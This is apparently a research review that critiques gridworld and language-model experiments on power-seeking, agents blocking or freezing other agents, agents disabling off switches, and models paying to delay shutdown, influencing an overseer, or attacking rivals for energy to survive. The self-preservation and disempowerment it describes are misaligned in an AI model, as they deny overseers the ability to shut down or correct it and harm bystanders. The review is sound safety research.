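Gladstone AI released the software behind these experiments as an open-source Python toolkit called POWERplay. It estimates POWER for one or two agents in worlds that users can design, and it can reproduce the figures in Harris and Suo's posts. Its developers hoped that a graduate student with some Python experience could start repeating the experiments within an hour and have new results within a week. No one seems to have published an independent replication of the two-agent results since.

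Repeating the original runs would confirm that the software gives the reported numbers, but it wouldn't test the assumptions about joint rewards and a frozen H. Harris and Suo say they ran hundreds of experiments and had room to describe only a handful. They think misalignment by default is fairly robust, but they admit that they could be wrong and that their conclusions rest on examples rather than a systematic study. They would especially like others to find settings in which the misalignment doesn't occur. The nine-cell grid with own-cell rewards is one such setting, and producing it requires only a small change to the reward function.

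## Blocking another agent in a maze

On the nine-cell grid, the agents could pass through each other, so neither could block the other. Harris and Suo changed this in a second set of two-agent experiments, which used a maze of corridors, junctions and dead ends. The maze has 31 open cells, so two agents that can share a cell have 31 × 31 = 961 possible joint states. Harris and Suo's "no-overlap rule" forbids sharing a cell, which leaves 31 × 30 = 930.

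Harris and Suo ran the maze with and without the rule, using short-sighted agents and then far-sighted ones. The agents' goals were independent each time (β = 0). As before, H's policy was frozen after training against a randomly moving A, and A then played its best reply. The POWER correlation α was negative in all four cases:

| | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
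| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The numbers in the bottom row are no lower than the ones above them, so looking further ahead didn't make the agents compete more. Without the rule, the longer horizon reduced misalignment, and with the rule it made no difference. The most misaligned agents were short-sighted and couldn't physically interact. These results are a problem for the simple form of the argument, in which far-sightedness by itself sets agents against each other.

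The table shows that contact affects far-sighted agents more than short-sighted ones, and in the opposite direction. The rule raised α by 0.09 at the short horizon and lowered it by 0.13 at the long one.

These comparisons reflect only the pattern of POWER across joint states, not the size of the differences. If every difference shrank to a tenth of its size, α would stay the same. For a single agent in the maze, most positions become more alike in POWER as γ rises, so an α of −0.45 may involve much smaller gains and losses at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.1.

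### Short-sighted agents in a corridor

Harris and Suo follow two joint states through the short-sighted experiments. H is in the same cell in both. In one, A is in the corridor cell next to H, and in the other, A is at a junction, where it has more moves.

When the agents can share cells, H's POWER is 0.680 with A in the corridor and 0.653 with A at the junction. As in the nine-cell grid, H does worse when A has more moves. H does best when it is at a junction and A is at a dead end. A's POWER depends almost entirely on its own position.

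Under the no-overlap rule, H can't step into the corridor cell while A is there, and its POWER in that joint state falls from 0.680 to 0.640. With A at the junction, H's POWER falls only from 0.653 to 0.651. This reverses the ranking of the two states, so H now has more POWER with A at the junction, even though A has more moves there.

A also has less POWER when the two agents are side by side, because H blocks it too. These shared losses pull the correlation upwards, which explains why the rule makes α less negative. A connected maze of 31 cells has at least 30 pairs of neighbouring cells, and the agents can occupy each pair in either order, so they are side by side in at least 60 of the 930 joint states, or about 6%.

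The size of the effect can be written down if being side by side is otherwise unrelated to POWER. Let p be the share of joint states in which the agents are neighbours, and let L_H and L_A be what each loses there. The rule then adds

p(1−p) × L_H × L_A

to the covariance between the two agents' POWER. This is positive whenever both lose. Part of the change in α could also come from the 31 shared-cell states, which count towards α only when the agents are allowed to overlap.

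The measurement shows only that being side by side is a poor position for both agents. It doesn't establish that they collaborate to avoid each other, as Harris and Suo describe. Two people who meet in a narrow passage are both worse off, but that doesn't mean they planned their routes to avoid meeting. A short-sighted agent will still move next to the other agent if its best reward is there.

### Shutting H into a dead end

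With far-sighted agents and no rule, the maps resemble those for a single far-sighted agent, and each agent has more POWER in the middle of the maze. H has less POWER when A is in the middle, but H's position has little effect on A's POWER.

The rule has a new effect in the upper right of the maze, where a corridor dead-ends. H has unusually little POWER in two cells of this corridor when A is close enough to block the exit. A's POWER is highest in those same joint states. In the example Harris and Suo enlarge, A is still two steps from the position where it could block H.

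It isn't obvious why A should benefit, since H has nothing that A could take. The reason probably lies in the way the experiment assigns rewards, and it can be followed in steps:

1. Each of A's rewards belongs to a joint state, so the arrangement A values most includes a particular position for H.
2. A can't move H. If H is free, its frozen policy takes it towards places that suit H, and A can only choose the best position for itself given where H goes.
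3. If A stands at the mouth of the corridor while H is inside, H can't leave. A can then keep the pair in arrangements that H would otherwise have ended by walking out.
4. These arrangements are extra places where the pair can settle. A doesn't need them if a better arrangement is available with H free, so having them available can only help A.
5. H loses access to the rest of the maze for as long as A stays. Its policy makes no allowance for this, because H trained with an A that moved at random. If A has three moves at the mouth, counting staying put, a random A would stay there for ten steps in a row only once in 59,049 attempts.

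The third step requires A's rewards to depend on where H is. If they depended only on A's own cell, as they might for a robot rewarded for reaching a particular plant, A would have no reason to block H for good unless the mouth was already the best place for A to stay. To keep H shut in, A would have to remain at the mouth and collect only the reward for that cell.

A's high POWER may also come from its head start to the rest of the maze when H is in the dead end and A is near the mouth. Under the rule, H can get in A's way too, and an H that settles in a narrow corridor can cut A off from everything beyond it. A could therefore benefit from the head start without ever stopping to block the corridor. The maps alone are not enough to distinguish this explanation from Harris and Suo's, although theirs fits the position of the peak well.

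### Why the effect appears at long horizons

Harris and Suo noticed the blocking effect while running the maze at many discount factors. They saw no sign that A gained from being able to block the corridor until γ passed about 0.9, when the evidence appeared fairly abruptly, which surprised them. They suggest that the option to block becomes apparent to A only once A is far-sighted enough to "realize" the option's long-term advantage. They didn't publish the data from these runs.

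The software computes A's best policy separately for each discount factor, so nothing in the program corresponds to a moment of realisation. When A is short-sighted, it gains little from blocking because it must first walk to the mouth. Everything after the first two steps carries only 1% of the total weight at γ = 0.1, compared with 98% at γ = 0.99.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the figure is already 81% at γ = 0.9. Another likely reason is that other differences in POWER fade as the horizon lengthens. The effect of an indefinite block doesn't fade in the same way, because the block changes where the pair can end up. Even a modest effect could stand out once the advantage of a central position has nearly disappeared.

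Plotting the change against γ also makes it look more sudden than it would if plotted against the agent's horizon. One common measure of the horizon is 1/(1−γ), the sum of the agent's discount weights, which rises from 1 to 10 as γ goes from 0 to 0.9, and from 10 to 100 as γ goes from 0.9 to 0.99. Harris and Suo list such shifts at high discount factors as a subject for further work, and a plot against 1/(1−γ) would be a simple place to start.

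A few joint states could account for the whole fall in α. On Harris and Suo's plot of the two agents' POWER, the blocking states are a handful of points in the corner where A's POWER is high and H's is low. If the correlation across 920 of the joint states was still −0.32, the value without the rule, ten more states could bring the overall correlation to −0.45. In each of those ten, H's POWER would have to be about 4.7 standard deviations below average and A's equally far above it. The fall in α is therefore compatible with a severe conflict in about 1% of joint states and no change elsewhere. Recalculating α without the blocking states would show how much of the fall they explain.

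### Having the option to block and using it

It is easy to go from these maps to the statement that a far-sighted AI traps the human. That statement runs together three claims:

- A benefits from being able to block H.
- A gives up its own options in order to block H.
- A does block H.

The maps support the claim that A benefits from being able to block, but they are evidence against the claim that A gives up its own options. Harris discussed this in a reply to a reader who asked about a negotiating tactic. In the reader's example, a buyer and a seller would both accept any price between $5,000 and $10,000 for a used car. The buyer publicly commits to paying no more than $5,000, and the seller's best response is to accept. The buyer gets a better deal despite having fewer options.

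Harris answered that the maze contains a strategy of this kind, because A can shut H in only by standing at the mouth of the corridor, where A's own options are limited. He wrote that in this case A "prefers to preserve its own options over constraining Agent H's options". A has more POWER when it is near enough to block the corridor than when it is blocking it.

"Prefers" here refers to an average over many goals. For a particular goal, A may do best by going to the mouth and staying there, however little POWER it has in that position. Turner and colleagues give a similar single-agent example, in which an action leads to less POWER but is still optimal for two thirds of goals. So the low POWER at the mouth and the high POWER nearby don't show whether A will leave the corridor open or close it.

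Being able to block H can increase A's POWER even if A would do so for few goals. Suppose A can bring both agents to rest in any of 30 joint states if it lets H go, and in either of two more if it keeps H shut in. The rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and γ is close to 1. The option to block raises A's POWER from 30/31 to 32/33, or from about 0.968 to 0.970. But A keeps H shut in only when one of the two extra states has the highest reward, which is true for 2 goals in 32, or about 6%.

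If the option to block H is what raises A's POWER, the share of goals for which A uses it can't be zero, because an unused option would add nothing to A's average. A threat or commitment can help in the car example because the other side reacts to it. But H's policy was fixed before the optimised A was introduced, so A can't gain by making H expect a block.

This gives a lower limit on how often A blocks. The average gain from the option is the share of goals for which A uses it, multiplied by the average gain when it does. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gain per step is at most 1, so the share is at least as large as the rise in POWER. In the example, the rise of 0.002 guarantees only that A blocks for at least 0.2% of goals, while the true figure is 6%. Even a careful reading of the maps would therefore leave a wide range of possible values for the share.

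Descriptions of the work have often missed this distinction. In *New Research*, the notes to a podcast interview with Edouard Harris, Jeremie Harris, who co-founded Gladstone AI with him, calls it "the first experimental demonstration of power-seeking in AI". Clark defines power-seeking as a tendency to move towards states that keep options open, and writes that researchers have now measured it in gridworlds, citing the POWERplay toolkit. But POWERplay mainly estimates how valuable states are. To measure power-seeking in Clark's sense, researchers would have to record where agents go. In Thorstad's terms, the maze results concern Goal Realization, but both descriptions treat them as evidence of Goal Pursuit.

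### Counting how often A blocks

Harris and Suo are more cautious than some of these descriptions. They call their findings existence proofs and describe the no-overlap rule as the simplest physical interaction they could think of. The blocking result, which comes from one corridor in one maze, shows that a rule about physical space can give one agent a valuable ability to constrain another whose goals are unrelated to its own. It remains an open question how common such corridors are and how often A would use them.

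The experiments do not measure the share of goals for which A actually blocks H. The software already computes a policy for each agent and each pair of reward functions, so an experimenter could place the agents in the maze, let them follow those policies, and record whether A blocks H. The experimenter could define a block as, say, 20 steps in a row in which A stays at the mouth of a dead end while H is inside and its policy selects moves toward the exit.

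The starting positions affect what the experiment measures. If every run began with H in the dead end and A two steps away, the results would show how often A takes the opportunity to block H when the experimenter provides it. Runs from random positions would show how often the opportunity arises and whether A goes out of its way to create it. Plotting A's POWER along each path, as Harris proposed for single agents, would show whether A tends to pass through the high-POWER states near the corridor or simply heads for the arrangement it values most.

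Some blocks would be accidental, because A may stop at the mouth for reasons unrelated to H. An experimenter could check by repeating each run with the same reward functions but with H elsewhere in the maze. If A goes to the mouth only when H is inside, it probably goes there to block H. The experimenter could also compare A with an agent that moves randomly. Ignoring H, a random walker in a 31-cell maze without loops spends about 3% of its time (3/91) in any given corridor cell, though it rarely stays there for long.

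The experiment would also need many mazes. A program could generate several hundred, with different numbers of dead ends and loops, and measure the blocking rate in each at several discount factors. Mazes with loops but no dead ends would be a good test of Harris and Suo's explanation, because a single agent can't shut another one in if every corridor has a second exit. The no-overlap rule should then make much less difference to α at γ = 0.99. If α fell just as far as in mazes with dead ends, something other than corridor-blocking would have to be responsible.

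In related work, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) have already used this kind of design. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* generated many gridworlds, followed the agents through whole episodes and compared a trained assistant with a random one. Experimenters could apply the design to the maze by building on Gladstone AI's POWERplay rather than writing new software from scratch.

The present H walks into the dead end whenever its goal takes it there, because its training gave it no sign that A might trap it. A further set of runs could retrain H against the optimised A, then retrain A against the new H, and count the blocks again. If H learned to stay out of the corridor when A was near, the number of blocks could fall almost to zero, but H would still lose the use of two cells of the maze. A count of blocks would miss that loss, so the experiment should also record how much reward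 H collects.

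## What trained agents do in gridworlds

Harris and Suo's program calculates each agent's policy, but a trained agent has to learn its own, so it may overlook a useful move or pick up a habit that doesn't help it reach its goal. Experiments with trained agents can therefore test what Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, which the maps of POWER do not settle.

### A user, a bystander and an assistant

Yang and colleagues built a set of gridworlds called Disempower-Grid to study an AI assistant that helps one person, the *user*, while another, the *bystander*, shares the space. Both people are simulated. Each takes the shortest route to a goal cell, earns a point for reaching it and then gets a new goal in another open cell. Walls and boxes can block their way. The assistant can move the boxes, and its training rewards it only for what happens to the user.

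Each grid is five cells by five, and an episode lasts 50 steps. At every step, Yang and colleagues estimate the bystander's empowerment, which here means how much information its next move carries about its position three steps later. Over a single step, a bystander in the open has two bits of empowerment, because its four moves lead to four different cells. With boxes on three sides, three of the moves leave it where it is, and its empowerment falls to about 0.8 bits. With boxes on all four sides, it has none.

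The estimate assumes that everyone else, including the assistant, moves at random during those three steps. It therefore reflects where the agents and boxes are now, not what the trained assistant is about to do. An assistant on its way to clear a path for the bystander gets no credit until it has moved the box.

Yang and colleagues then compare the trained assistant with one that acts at random in the same layout. They say the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over the episode is lower with it than with the random one.

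They also prove a theorem about when this must happen. They define a trade-off as an action that raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's, both compared with what the random assistant would bring about. Suppose each trade-off lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least δ, the trained assistant makes η more trade-offs than the random one (with later ones counting for less), and everything else it does differently raises the bystander's empowerment by at most ε. Then the bystander loses empowerment overall if ηδ > ε. For example, five extra trade-offs that each lower the bystander's empowerment by 0.2 bits add up to a loss of one bit, which gains of 0.6 bits elsewhere can't offset.

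This follows almost directly from the definition of ε, which covers every other difference between the two assistants. We can learn how often training produces an assistant like this only by training some.

### How often the bystander lost empowerment

Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities and trained assistants with two objectives. One objective rewards the assistant for increasing the user's empowerment. The other, called goal inference, rewards it for helping the user reach the goal they seem to be pursuing. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

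| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The range from 27% to 96% is less alarming than it sounds, because Yang and colleagues count any loss to the bystander, however small. An assistant that affected the bystander at random would make things slightly worse about half the time. Only the 96% is far above that rate. Most of the other figures are within about two standard errors of 50%, and the 27% and 31% are well below it.

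The random assistant is also an odd benchmark. In the last row, it sometimes freezes the bystander too, which may be one reason the trained assistant looks comparatively harmless at 27%.

The layouts aren't typical spaces either. The program that generates them puts boxes around the user at the start, so the assistant has boxes to clear away and must put them somewhere. Results can be very different in other layouts. In a separate set of 110 layouts, where agents had to pick up a key before entering their goal, assistants rewarded for the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106.

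The comparison between the two objectives is more informative because both were tested on the same layouts. The choice of objective made no reliable difference when the assistant could move only the boxes next to it. When the assistant could also freeze the bystander for three steps at a time, the rate was 27% with one objective and 96% with the other.

As an explanation, Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant rewarded for the user's empowerment gains little from stopping the bystander, because its estimates already assume that the bystander moves randomly. With goal inference, on their account, the bystander's movements interfere with the user reaching a particular cell, and freezing the bystander prevents this. In one layout they examined closely, the assistant froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user.

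Giving the assistant more abilities didn't always increase the harm. Among assistants rewarded for the user's empowerment, the rate of harm fell from 56% to 31% when they could move any box instead of only those beside them. Yang and colleagues think the extra freedom gave these assistants more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. But each row of the table uses a different set of layouts, so comparisons between rows are less reliable than comparisons within a row.

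The researchers also looked at the layouts with the largest losses, where the assistants restricted the bystander in several ways. One assistant that could only push boxes shoved them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another learned, though not in every training run, to arrange boxes to form a narrow gap and stand in it, much as A can stand at the mouth of the corridor in Harris and Suo's maze.

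In a third layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. The trained assistant took away nothing the bystander had at the start, so this counts as disempowerment only because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box.

As a possible remedy, Yang and colleagues trained assistants to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts with keys where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward.

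All this is indirect evidence about instrumental convergence, because Turner and colleagues' conjecture is about agents with almost any goal, while these assistants aim to help one particular user. Also, the assistants rewarded for the user's empowerment seek options because their training rewards it, so their behaviour can't show that agents with other goals would come to seek options as a means to those goals.

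The assistants trained with goal inference are better evidence. Their reward doesn't involve the bystander, yet they learned to freeze it because this helped with something else. But this evidence covers only one kind of goal in 100 layouts, and the conjecture needs evidence from many kinds. The bystander also never learns to avoid an assistant that keeps freezing it, just as H never adapts to A.

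### Off switches and what agents learn about them

Researchers have tested how trained agents respond to shutdown since at least 2017, when Leike and colleagues included an off switch in their collection of gridworlds. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. On the way, it must cross a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the episode ends at 100 steps. A button off the direct route disables the interruption.

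Suppose the direct route takes eight steps and the detour to the button that disables the off switch adds four. An agent that ignores the button gets 42 points half the time and −100 the other half, for an average of −29. An agent that presses it gets 38 every time, so pressing it is the best policy for this reward. The designers wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions, so they also kept a safety score, hidden from the agent, that excludes interrupted episodes.

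Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, with the same reward on the same grid. A2C learned to press the button. As earlier theoretical work had predicted, Rainbow did not.

The difference comes from how the algorithms learn. The interruption replaces the agent's move left with a move up, which leaves it in the same cell. Rainbow treats what follows as a result of moving up. It therefore estimates the value of moving left only from uninterrupted attempts, so the detour to the button looks like four wasted steps. A2C learns from the rewards its own behaviour brings in, including the losses from interruptions, so pressing the button looks worthwhile.

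Rainbow's behaviour also depended on how it was implemented, and Leike and colleagues had to change their software so that it learned from the move that took place instead of the one the agent had chosen. Both algorithms had the same reward function, so counting reward functions could not have predicted which algorithm would press the button. The theorems about optimal policies apply to A2C here but give the wrong answer for Rainbow.

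An agent can also get a good safety score by misunderstanding the test. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the same gridworlds into text and had four language models play them. The prompts showed the grid and listed the available moves but didn't explain the aim or the rewards. On the off-switch test, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a safety score of about 41, roughly the maximum.

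The model's written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an item to collect and so walked straight into the cell. When it could no longer move, it concluded that it had picked the item up. It didn't resist the interruption, which it had failed to recognise. GPT-4.1-mini scored about −46 in episodes of at most 50 steps, which suggests that it rarely reached the goal. Its low score is therefore not evidence that it was trying to stay on.

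### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tried to train agents that have no preference about when they shut down. In their main gridworld, an episode lasts four steps unless the agent moves onto a button that adds four more. The best coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a short episode and 3 in a long one.

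Experimenters trained ten agents with an ordinary reward for collecting coins. The agents almost always pressed a button that delayed shutdown, then collected the coin worth 3. They learned to do this even though they got no reward for staying on, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. But the experimenters had put the most valuable coin where agents could reach it only by delaying shutdown. To test whether agents generally tend to delay shutdown, the experimenters would have to place the coins at random and count how often agents pressed the button.

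Another ten agents learned from a reward called DReST, short for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". Each agent plays the same grid 64 times in a row and can't remember earlier rounds. In round i, the reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(n − (i−1)/k) × c/m

Here n is the number of times the agent has already chosen an episode of this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in an episode of that length. Thornley and colleagues set λ to 0.9. Dividing by m makes the best short episode worth as much as the best long one. The other factor makes a length less rewarding the more often the agent has chosen it. For example, if the agent pressed the button in both of the first two rounds, the reward in the third is multiplied by 0.9 if it presses the button again and by about 1.11 if it doesn't.

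An agent with no memory can't alternate between the two lengths, so the best it can do is press the button with probability one half and collect the best available coin either way. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for this reward does both. The trained agents came close, pressing the button about half the time and collecting 90% of the value available for the length they had chosen, compared with 94% for the ordinary agents.

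Training an agent never to press the button may not be safer. Thornley and colleagues worry that an agent that preferred short episodes might try to get itself shut down, perhaps by behaving badly on purpose.

Thornley and colleagues argue against the idea that an agent that chooses at random would resist shutdown half the time in the real world. They say that a real-world agent can usually change only the probability of shutdown and has to give something up to do so. They compare an agent that made this sacrifice to a person who freely decides to settle a choice by flipping a coin and then pays to bias the coin. They expect training to remove such self-defeating behaviour from advanced agents, though they call the full argument somewhat speculative.

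*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this training carries over to new situations. Neural networks were trained on 976 gridworlds and tested on 200 others. The neutrality score is 1 if an agent chooses both lengths equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The agents trained with DReST scored about 0.75, which corresponds to choosing one length about 79% of the time. The ordinary agents scored 0. An agent that always avoided the button would also score 0, so this score alone doesn't show that the ordinary agents delayed shutdown.

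The DReST agents were also 11% to 18% more "useful" on the new grids than ordinary agents. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that Cullen and colleagues measure performance relative to the length of the episode. If the best coin is worth 2 in a short episode and 4 in a long one, an agent that chooses each length half the time can get the maximum score while collecting 3 on average, but one that always chooses the long episode can collect 4. The DReST agents may therefore be less useful in the ordinary sense. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this in future work.

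The team's newest results, in the June 2026 post *Towards shutdownable agents*, come from language models. The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on written choices between short and long tasks. They then gave them a different kind of problem, in which the models could pay to make a later shutdown more likely.

Giving up points to make the long task more likely lowers the model's score whatever the length of the task, but it raises the expected score. Suppose a model gets 4 points for a short task and 10 for a long one, with an equal chance of each, for an average of 7. If it gives up one point to raise the chance of the long task to 90%, it gets 3 or 9, and its average rises to 8.4. A model that maximises its expected score should give up the point, but a neutral one shouldn't.

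The researchers read each model's probability of paying to delay shutdown directly from the model. After DReST training, the average fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. For both models, paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the problems before training and on fewer than 1% afterward. The second result sounds more decisive than it is, because a model that sampled its choices from these probabilities would still pay in roughly a quarter to a third of cases.

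Llama also overgeneralized from its training and tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length. In an earlier test, a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to reduce the chance of an early shutdown. It chose to do so 91% of the time after ordinary training and 47% of the time after DReST training.

Another approach makes the agent short-sighted when it decides whether to accept shutdown. In an experiment in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), an agent learns to reach a goal square and to accept or reject a shutdown signal. One version has a discount factor of 0. Its immediate reward is its own estimate of what it could earn, with a discount factor of 0.95, if it rejected shutdown. It gets this reward whether it accepts or rejects, plus 8 points for accepting, so accepting is always better. The estimate still includes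 distant rewards, which lets the agent plan its route to the goal.

These methods are consistent with the theory of instrumental convergence because they change the agent's preferences or its horizon so that the theory's assumptions no longer hold. The experiments test how reliably training can make these changes.

### Language models competing for energy

Cullen and colleagues cite several recent experiments in which leading language models resisted shutdown in artificial settings. It is hard to know whether this behaviour comes from reasoning about a goal, because these models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about people trying to stay alive.

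*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) illustrates the problem with a simulation based on Sugarscape, a 1996 model of simple agents that compete for resources on a grid. Here, language models control the agents. An agent uses two units of energy to move and one to stay still, and it dies if it runs out. Agents can collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill others and take their energy. The instructions describe these rules but don't tell the agents to survive or give them any other goal.

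In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other energy on the grid. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in 50%. The other five models, including two versions of Claude, never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials.

The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the reported averages and standard deviations also fit six trials per model. GPT-4o's 83% would then be five attacks in six trials. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

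Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure from the north of the grid. On a safe map, seven of the eight models always complied. When the route crossed poison and the instructions warned that stepping on it would soon be fatal, four models complied only a third of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time. The researchers say larger models put the task ahead of their own survival here, which makes it hard to claim that survival behaviour simply grows with capability.

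They attribute the behaviour to survival habits that the models absorbed from human text. If they are right, the process differs from instrumental convergence. Except in the treasure task, the agents had no assigned goal that survival would help them achieve. Some of the agents' messages also sound like lines from a story. One agent wrote, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

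When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%. The energy costs and the consequences of death were the same, so an agent calculating how to stay alive had no reason to change its behaviour. The drop therefore also suggests that GPT-4o was imitating what a character would do in that kind of scene. Masumori and Ikegami instead suggest that its attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because they became rare when the situation was only a game. However, each condition had only six trials, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the added sentence had no effect.

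A better test would give the agents a task and vary whether survival helps with it. Half of them might have to deliver a message in 20 steps' time, while the other half would have already delivered it and have nothing left to do. Attacks should be much rarer in the second group if they are instrumental, but about equally common in both groups if the models are imitating human survival stories.

### Many goals in one world

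A test of instrumental convergence should train agents on many independently drawn goals in the same world and count how often they restrict others. None of these studies does this. They mostly keep the agent's goal the same and change its surroundings, abilities or training. Comparing eight language models isn't a substitute, because the models learned from overlapping text and their goals, if they have any, are unlikely to be independent.

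An experimenter could adapt Disempower-Grid by assigning a random reward to each arrangement of the boxes instead of rewarding the assistant for helping the user. They would then train a separate agent on each set of random rewards. Yang and colleagues report that training one assistant in one environment takes about three minutes on a single graphics card, so 1,000 sets of rewards would take about 50 hours.

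The experimenter should compare each trained agent with one that stands still as well as one that moves at random. If the only comparison were with the random agent, failing to free a trapped bystander would count as restricting it. It would also help to set a minimum loss of empowerment that counts as restriction, and to repeat the training at several discount factors. If agents with γ = 0.99 restricted the bystander much more often than agents with γ = 0.5, that would support the claim that looking further ahead leads to conflict. If the rates were similar, the agents would probably just be getting in the way.
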